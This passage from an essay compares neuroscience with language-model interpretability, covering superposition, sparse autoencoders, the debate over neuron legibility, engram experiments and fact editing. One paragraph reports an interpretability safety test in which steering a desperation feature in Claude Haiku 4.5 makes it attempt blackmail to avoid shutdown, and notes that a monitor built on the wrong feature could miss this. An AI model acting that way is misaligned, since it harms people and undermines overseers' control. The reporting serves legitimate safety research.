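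A power law of this kind has a long tail. If the share fell exactly as 1/*n* over 2,800 patterns, the first 10 would account for 34 per cent of the total, the first 100 for 61 per cent and the first 1,000 for 88 per cent. Any short list is therefore incomplete, with no natural cutoff. The mouse's brain may not use most of the tail. In simpler experiments, about ten patterns are often enough, but Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli pointed out in 2015 that this may be because the tasks are so simple. If an animal only ever reaches for eight targets, the task limits how complex its neural activity is likely to be.

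Barlow could not have made any of these recordings, so instruments again accounted for part of the delay. But the better recordings produced good evidence for both single-cell and population codes. Concept cells in the hippocampus look much as Barlow expected and prefrontal cells do not, so the unit of the code may well depend on the region and on what the animal is doing.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

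Single neurons in AI models may be meaningful units too, because each one applies its function *f* to its own sum, separately from its neighbours. Without *f*, an engineer could replace each neuron with a mixture of several and adjust the next layer's weights so that the network behaved the same, and no particular set of neurons would be special. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) formalizes this argument. It also notes that single neurons are hard to study in both brains and models because judging what is "interpretable" is subjective and neurons with mixed selectivity are everywhere.

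Early work on image networks found many neurons that detected something people could name, like the car detector in InceptionV1. But *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and others, made features the basic unit instead of neurons, and defined them as directions in activation space. One reason was that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

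Other researchers doubted that easily interpretable neurons deserved the attention they received. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image networks and found that interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons", mattered no more to performance than confusing ones. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), warned that relying on intuition about single neurons had already caused illusory progress. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, patterns across many neurons give more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than single neurons do.

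Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each over many neurons. Take three features and only two neurons, and let the two activations be the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. The network can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

Feature A: (1, 0)

Feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)

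Feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a feature by adding its direction to the activations. It reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction, adding the two products, and setting any negative sum to zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the final readings are 1, 0 and 0, and the network has recovered all three features correctly from two numbers. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

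The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. This is plausible for language, since few sentences concern both Korean grammar and tax law. Thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that barely interfere. But individual neurons become hard to interpret. In the example, all three features affect the first neuron, and no neuron is dedicated to B.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two features can share two neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For instance, one feature might raise both activations while the other raises the first and lowers the second.

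### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

If a network has folded its features together, researchers must unfold them before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *c*)

*x*′ = *Dz* + *d*

Here *z* is a long list that gives the strength of each feature, and *x*′ is the reconstruction of *x*. *D* is the dictionary, with one direction per feature, *E* computes the strengths, and *c* and *d* are stored offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

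|*x* − *x*′|² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In 2023 Anthropic applied this method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. According to *Towards monosemanticity*, one neuron was active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations. The autoencoder split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which were far easier to name than the neurons.

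The reconstruction always leaves something out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measured the damage by replacing a model's real activations with the reconstruction at a single layer. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers who want to trace a computation from layer to layer have to replace activations at several layers, which can make the damage worse. Bushnaq suspected that many people had missed the problem because papers report the increase in loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts, on a linear scale. Loss gets harder to reduce as it falls, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is a much bigger setback than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

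Researchers can also find features that aren't there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Under the standard statistics of the time, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal methods can similarly yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call them a valuable tool and present a new variety.

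### The return to the neuron

Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to check whether the unfolding was needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared the features of sparse autoencoders with a language model's own neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that computations involve about as few neurons as features, so neurons are no worse a starting point for tracing a circuit.

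*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, made a much broader claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to discover the original polysemantic neurons. He now argued that he and others had misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. Cammarata and Olah had also found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata writes that nothing in the network reads that combination back out, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example of the right form.

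Early on, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which Cammarata blames on the network's design. When he retrained it with ordinary modern improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Their neurons did not show the mixing of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

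He attributes much of the remaining mess to how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final state would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step was a reasonable extension of the one before. Quian Quiroga's cell for Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow could be explained the same way, but nobody could watch it develop.

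Cammarata's headline figure comes from audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in most current models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones, while he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

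This is not strictly a fifty-fold improvement, because the two projects examined different models with different tools, one counted neurons and the other poles, and the OpenAI project scored explanations by an automatic test. Cammarata calls the 90 per cent preliminary. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing", and he gave it because early readers felt lost without a number.

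His colleagues published firmer evidence a month later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Then they traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and sorted its strong firings by the job they do. Most neurons had a single job or one that far outweighed the rest, though a few were truly polysemantic.

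Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage or whether the passage was random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, for strong activations only. Putting the predictions in place of the real values undid 73 per cent of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
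- Agents wrote new text to set the neuron off, and got stronger activations than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text takes little precision. The second is much more demanding, and 73 per cent is impressive for a sentence or two of English. Bushnaq's yardstick translates a rise in loss into lost computing power, using the published "Chinchilla" formula for how the two are related. By that measure, a model with a loss of 2.0 that gets 2.9 per cent worse performs like one trained with about a third of the computing power. The figure is rough and would differ for Qwen, but the discarded activations evidently contributed something to its performance.

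An earlier result seems to conflict with this picture. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect, and that weaker ones often come from quite different inputs. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of the influence to the top and bottom 3 per cent of activations. The results may differ partly because Oikarinen and Weng studied vision models, and partly because of where the cutoff for extreme activations is set.

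*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed the word "John" when it fired for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automated description of what made the neuron fire did not mention John.

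In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1 per cent of the time. They also found that facts are distributed across neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually takes changes to many of them. The neurons involved mostly stood for related concepts, though, so a researcher could still read how the model arrived at the fact. The companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

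Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains financially if customers and investors believe that models are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to results from outside the company. Arora and colleagues published theirs nine months before Cammarata's essay, and Shone and Dunlap used a different model and method.

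### How many neurons at once

Several researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays replies collected by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his objection that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata agrees that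 the work is not a full solution and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's word "hunch" fits the essay better than it fits the experiments that followed, but those have gaps too. Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post by a group writing as inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted the neurons each model had to keep per token.

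| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to handle a token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply, to 286,000 in the largest model. If each of those neurons had a perfect ten-word description, a full account of how the model handles one token would run to nearly three million words.

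The group also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse when the count includes its "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had excluded. The model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens, so each neuron received only a narrow range of text. The group has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90 per cent claim itself, which concerns what each neuron means rather than how many are needed.

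The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is most useful where a model does something new, and asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Gao and Ganguli make a similar point about animals performing simple tasks. Descriptions that work on ordinary web text may be of little use for understanding a model in an unusual situation.

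The speed of this exchange is relevant to timelines. About six weeks passed between Cammarata's essay and a test on 23 models, because anyone can download the weights and run the experiment. Neuroscience took 47 years to get from Barlow's paper to Stringer's recording of 10,000 cells.

### Legible neurons in an illegible computation

Suppose that Cammarata is right and nearly every neuron has one main job. It still does not follow that anyone can say what the network computes. Take two inputs that are each either 0 or 1, and two neurons that turn negative sums into zero. The first adds the inputs, so it counts how many are on. The second adds them and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both are on. Both neurons are perfectly legible. Now compare two networks that differ only in how strongly the output subtracts the second neuron:

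| Inputs that are on | First neuron | Second neuron | Output: first − 2 × second | Output: first − second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One network computes whether exactly one input is on, and the other computes whether at least one is on. An AI agent that described when each neuron fires would write the same two descriptions for both networks.

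This is not an obstacle with two neurons, because a researcher can read the weight and work out the rest. Shone and Dunlap's attention to outputs is a step in that direction. But there are about 41 billion possible pairs among 286,000 neurons, not counting groups of three. Many pairs will not interact, but a description of each neuron does not show which pairs do.

The connections may also be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greatest, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Neurons communicate through the residual stream, so if this is right, researchers would still need to separate the features that overlap there, as sparse autoencoders try to do.

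Researchers do not agree on what to look for between neurons. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field lacks a clear account of what a circuit is or where one ends. The author came to think that questions of definition that had seemed minor were the main source of confusion.

Hilton's group holds that someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without running it on examples. They have tried to meet this strict standard on very small networks. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next one they worked on seriously has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and its only task is to find the second-largest of ten numbers. They have not managed to explain it fully, even though they have every weight and can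 run it as often as they like.

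## Switching memories on and off in brains and models

Researchers can change part of a network they cannot explain and see what happens, which can test whether the network uses the activity that a decoder picks up. Since 2009 neuroscientists have erased, revived and fabricated memories in mice, and since 2022 AI researchers have rewritten single facts in language models. Most of these researchers could not read what they were changing.

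### Erasing a fear

Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues reported the first deliberate erasure in *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009). They played mice a tone and gave them a shock, which normally teaches a mouse to freeze when it hears the tone. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala but involves only some of the neurons there, scattered among the others. The researchers therefore influenced in advance which neurons the memory would use.

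They used a virus to give a small share of the neurons extra CREB, a protein that makes a neuron easier to excite. Josselyn reports in *Continuing the search for the engram* (2010) that these boosted neurons were three times as likely as their neighbours to be active after fear training or a memory test. In specially bred mice, the virus also made the neurons it entered vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which mouse cells normally survive. An injection of the toxin after training killed the boosted neurons, and the mice then froze little when they heard the tone.

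Killing a similar number of randomly chosen neurons left the memory intact, so the damage alone did not explain the loss. Killing neurons that had been boosted after the training also left the memory intact. The mice that had lost the memory still lacked it 12 days later, but they could learn to fear the tone again, which shows that the amygdala still worked.

A team led by Yu Zhou temporarily silenced boosted neurons instead of killing them. According to *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, the mice remembered the tone less well while the neurons were silenced, but normally otherwise. A mouse with a blocked memory can therefore behave just like one whose memory is gone.

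### Tagging a memory and replaying it

Han's experiment showed that a memory needs certain neurons. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, asked whether making such neurons fire is enough to bring a memory back. They proceeded as follows:

1. They bred mice whose neurons make a protein called tTA whenever they switch on *c-fos*, a gene that becomes active in neurons that have recently fired. A virus then carried the gene for channelrhodopsin, which makes a neuron fire under blue light, into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Neurons can use this gene only with the help of tTA.
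2. They fed the mice doxycycline, a drug that blocks tTA, and shone blue light into the dentate gyrus while the mice explored box A. No neuron had channelrhodopsin yet, so the mice hardly froze.
3. They stopped the drug for two days and then shocked the mice in a different box, B. Neurons that were active in this period made channelrhodopsin, which tagged them.
4. They restarted the drug to prevent any further tagging.
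5. They put the mice back in box A, where nothing bad had ever happened, and switched on the light. The tagged neurons fired and the mice froze.

The mice froze for about 15 per cent of the time under the light, compared with about 60 per cent for mice that return to a box where they received shocks. Some of the shortfall came from the method, which also tagged neurons that were active during whatever else the mice did in the two days without the drug. Shortening this period to one day raised freezing to about 25 per cent, and tagging and lighting both sides of the brain raised it to about 35 per cent.

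Three groups of mice ruled out simpler explanations. Mice that went through the same steps without a shock did not freeze, and neither did mice whose neurons glowed but did not respond to light. In the third group, the researchers tagged neurons while the mice explored a harmless box C, restarted the drug, and then gave the shocks in box B. These mice had a fear memory, but shining light on the neurons tagged in box C did not trigger it.

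In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues used the same tools to create a false memory, in an experiment that Science in the Classroom's *Implanting false memories* reprints with notes. They tagged neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless box. The next day they shocked the mice in a second box while using light to reactivate the tagged neurons. Eight mice treated this way later froze in the first box, where nobody had shocked them, but not in a third box. Six mice without channelrhodopsin did not show the effect. The true memory was weaker than normal, though, since the treated mice froze less in the second box than mice shocked there without the light.

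The procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The sets of neurons activated by two different boxes overlapped by about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus but by 30 per cent in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggested that CA1 may depend more on when neurons fire than on which ones do. Later experiments did produce recall from CA1 by flashing the light four times a second instead of 20, which supports the idea that timing matters.

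### Memories that survive amnesia

In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used light to look for memories that mice seemed to have lost. Right after the shock, they injected some mice with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, which memories normally need to last. The next day these mice froze much less in the box than untreated ones. A day later, shining light on the tagged neurons made both groups freeze equally. Back in the original box on the third day, the drugged mice still showed amnesia.

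When the researchers disrupted learning itself by suppressing CA1 during the shock, later activating the tagged neurons with light had no effect, so the light was not simply creating a fear that the mice had never learned. They concluded that the drug had blocked access to the memory without destroying it, possibly because the pattern of connections between the tagged neurons had survived.

Memory traces can also survive ordinary forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged neurons in 17-day-old mice during a shock. Mice normally forget such early experiences, but shining light on the tagged neurons still made these mice freeze as adults, at 63 days old.

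These results complicate Han's claim of erasure, because parts of the memory could have survived outside the boosted neurons that were killed. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, looked for such parts across the whole mouse brain. They counted neurons in 247 regions that were active while mice rested in their home cages, received a shock in a box, or remembered the shock. In 117 regions, activity rose clearly during both learning and recall, so those regions probably hold part of the engram.

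Roy and colleagues then tagged and lit neurons in 12 regions. The light produced recall in nine of them, including parts of the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It did not produce recall in two sensory areas that the survey had ruled out. It also failed in a part of the thalamus that had passed the survey, but where the neurons active during learning had not reactivated during natural recall. Lighting randomly labelled neurons in the successful regions did not make mice freeze.

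They also used a drug to activate tagged neurons in several regions at once. Mice froze more with each added region, up to three. A fourth made no difference, but by then the mice were already freezing about as much as during natural recall.

### Replay without reading

These researchers could replay a memory without reading it because they had arranged the experience themselves. A tag shows only that a neuron was active during a certain period. Liu's unshocked mice had about as many tagged neurons as the shocked ones, and the tags glowed about as brightly, so nobody could have told from the tags alone which mice would freeze under the light.

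Engram experiments are like recording a speech in a language you don't know and playing it to an audience that does, with the mouse's own brain as the audience. If the audience laughs, the recording has preserved the joke, but you still don't know what it was. O’Sullivan objects that tagging methods give "the impression that the physical basis of engrams has been discovered" although it remains unclear what information the tagged cells carry, or whether they carry any.

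The tag is also an uncertain sign of which neurons matter to a memory. In *ΔFosB accumulation in hippocampal granule cells drives cFos pattern separation*, mice learned to navigate a water maze. The neurons that switched on *c-fos* in the dentate gyrus changed dramatically from day to day, even in well-trained mice. Yet silencing the neurons from the first day affected performance days later, so neurons without a fresh tag can matter to the memory. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* adds that light also changes the excitability of nearby untagged neurons, so the tagged ones may not account for the whole effect.

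In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) came closer to reading neural activity before replaying any of it. They trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track, stop in a reward zone and lick for sugar water. They recorded about 600 neurons at a time, identified the place cells and the part of the track each one corresponded to, and then used a laser to activate chosen cells.

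When the researchers activated place cells for the reward zone before a mouse had reached it, the mouse began licking early. On average, only about 14 of the targeted cells responded, and the effect was larger in sessions where more did. When the researchers activated place cells for the start of the track, mice ran past the reward zone more often. Activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells did not increase licking, so extra activity alone did not cause the early licking.

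Robinson and colleagues chose neurons based on what they represented and correctly predicted how the mice would act. This is good evidence that mice use their place cells. But the researchers learned what each cell represented by recording it while they knew where the mouse was on the track, which they could not have done for an experience that nobody had observed.

### Rewriting a fact in a language model

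The classic editing experiment in language models dates from 2022. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues wanted to know where the model GPT-2 XL kept facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They developed a method called causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
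2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, from one layer and one word. The more the probability recovers, the more that activation matters to the answer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across about 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Causal tracing also replays a memory without reading it, since the researchers could copy the saved numbers back without knowing how they encoded Seattle.

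Meng and colleagues inferred that certain weights in the middle layers work like a lookup table. In this picture, a grid of weights *W* turns a list of numbers for the subject, the key *k*, into a list that carries facts about it, the value *Wk*. To replace the old value with a new one, *v*, their editing method ROME changes the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

Here *u*ᵀ*k* means multiplying the matching entries of *u* and *k* and adding up the products. The new weights turn *k* into exactly *v* for any choice of *u*, but the choice affects other facts.

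Suppose the value is a single number, 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are (1, 0.5), so both landmarks get a value of 1. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a researcher could set *u* equal to its key, which changes the weights to (−1, 0.5). The tower then gets −1, but the Louvre's value also moves towards Rome's, to −0.2. With *u* = (0.8, −0.6), the weights become (−1, 2), and the tower gets −1 while the Louvre stays at 1. ROME uses the *u* that least changes the values for keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text.

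The researchers found the key by running the model on the subject's name, and the new value by adjusting it automatically until the model gave the answer they wanted. Even here, neither step involved reading the fact from the weights.

The edits often worked, but their success did not show that causal tracing had found where the model stored its facts. Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection in 2023 by editing facts at different layers of GPT-J, a larger model. Edits frequently succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the tracing result for a fact was almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit. Editing a layer can change the model's answer even if the original fact came from somewhere else.

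Researchers can misread features in a similar way. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that the features of a sparse autoencoder that respond most clearly to a topic are rarely the ones that make a model write about it. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe the same problem in two features that seemed to stand for "green". Both features were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and the usual descriptions of them were similar. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's connections to later features suggested that it concerned the colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers then asked for the code for green,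 suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They repeated the test on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given question, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it had only examples of text that activated each feature. It scored 0.381 when it also had the features' connections to later ones, and 0.355 with the best combination of information. The groups were deliberately hard, but the results show that a plausible label may reveal little about what a feature does.

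This also matters for safety tests. The team examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refused. Strengthening one feature led it to attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. Only that feature had connections suggesting the model would act on desperation instead of discussing it. A monitor built on one of the others might have missed the behaviour.

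### What an intervention can explain

A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the particular job it does, which is harder to establish. For example, one of the nine regions where Roy and colleagues triggered recall was the periaqueductal grey, a part of the brainstem that helps to produce freezing. Shining light on its tagged neurons could make the mouse freeze either by reviving its memory of the box or by triggering the freezing without the memory.

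Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015). When the researchers suddenly silenced a region of a finch's brain, its song deteriorated at once. But when they destroyed the same region permanently, the song recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that normally received signals from the region, which made the region look more essential to singing than it was. Han's result does not have this problem, because the mice showed no sign of recovering their memory after 12 days.

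In language models, deleting a component can instead make it seem less important than it is. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that when researchers delete an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 points only when the first is missing. Deleting the first head lowers the score by only 1 point, so it seems to matter a third as much as it does. Some of this self-repair happens because the model rescales its activations before its final step, so removing one contribution makes the others larger.

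Researchers can learn more by comparing several interventions. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues studied mice that had to remember briefly which movement to make. During the wait, neurons on both sides of the motor cortex showed activity that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

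Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into five principles for interpretability research:

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, check whether a population or circuit explains it better, and the reverse.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. State what a component is supposed to do, and work out what should change, and what should not, if that is right.
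4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from how the parts work together. The experiment on the two sides of the motor cortex is their example.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and use it to reconsider the original unit. In language models, the overall procedure a circuit follows can stay fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

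They add a "principle 0", that every result depends on how researchers measure it. When researchers put saved activations back into a model, as in causal tracing, the results can vary with how they corrupt the input and score the output.

The paper contains no test of whether researchers who follow the principles reach better explanations, but the third principle does help sort the experiments described here. Ramirez's experiment goes beyond causal relevance. If the tagged neurons stood for the first box, pairing them with a shock should have made mice fear that box and no other, and it did. Goel and colleagues likewise guessed what a feature was for and correctly predicted a question on which it would matter. Their guess was more specific, since they could say that the feature concerned colour codes, while Ramirez and colleagues could not say whether the neurons stood for the box's smell,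 floor, lighting or some mixture of them.

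## Reading memory from wiring or weights alone

The researchers who revived mouse memories with light had arranged the experiences themselves. With an unfamiliar brain, they would have only its structure to work from. The closest thing neuroscientists have to a model's weight file is a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, they usually cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one slice to the next.

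A static record of the brain's structure could be enough in principle to read memories. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory, so whatever stores the memory must last without that activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, found neuroscientists divided on whether anyone could read memories even from a perfectly preserved brain.

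### A complete map of a worm

John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, which are nearly the same in every animal. The map had a gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* criticises earlier attempts to fill it, which assumed that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the rest.

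Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well a worm's wiring predicts where signals go in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope and switched on one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Their strict statistical test detected a signal passing from one neuron to the other in 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent.

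They then simulated the same experiment on a computer. They used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of the connection, and gene activity to guess whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. To score the simulation they used *R*², which compares its errors with those of a much lazier guess:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Here *y*ᵢ is the measured response for pair *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted response, and *ȳ* is the average of the measured responses. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. If the real responses are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, the score is 1 − 8/2 = −3. The worm simulation scored below zero. It had some use, because pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but guessing the average every time would have predicted the sizes of the responses better than using the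 map did.

The guessed strengths and signs of the connections seemed the likely cause of the poor predictions, so Randi and colleagues had a computer choose the values that best fitted their measurements, without allowing any connection that was not on the map. The predictions improved but were still poor. Some signals were evidently travelling by routes missing from the map.

Neurons can also release chemicals into the surrounding fluid, where they affect any neuron with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, yet switching it on activated several neurons that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way, and they think the true number is higher.

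The simulation's assumptions about timing could explain part of the mismatch, and the modified worms crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed even before the researchers immobilised them. But some of the disagreement is visible without the simulation, because many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse passed no detectable signal. Diffusing chemicals may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

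### What a connectome leaves out

Randi and colleagues list several things that anatomy omits or leaves ambiguous. Few of them have any counterpart in a language model.

| Missing or unclear in a connectome | In a language model |
|---|---|
| How strong each connection is | The weight file gives the exact number |
| Whether it excites or inhibits | The number is positive or negative |
| How quickly the signal acts | The layers run in a fixed order |
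| Signals that travel outside synapses | There are none |
| Chemicals that strengthen or select connections according to the animal's state | Attention heads adjust, for each input, how much one word affects another |

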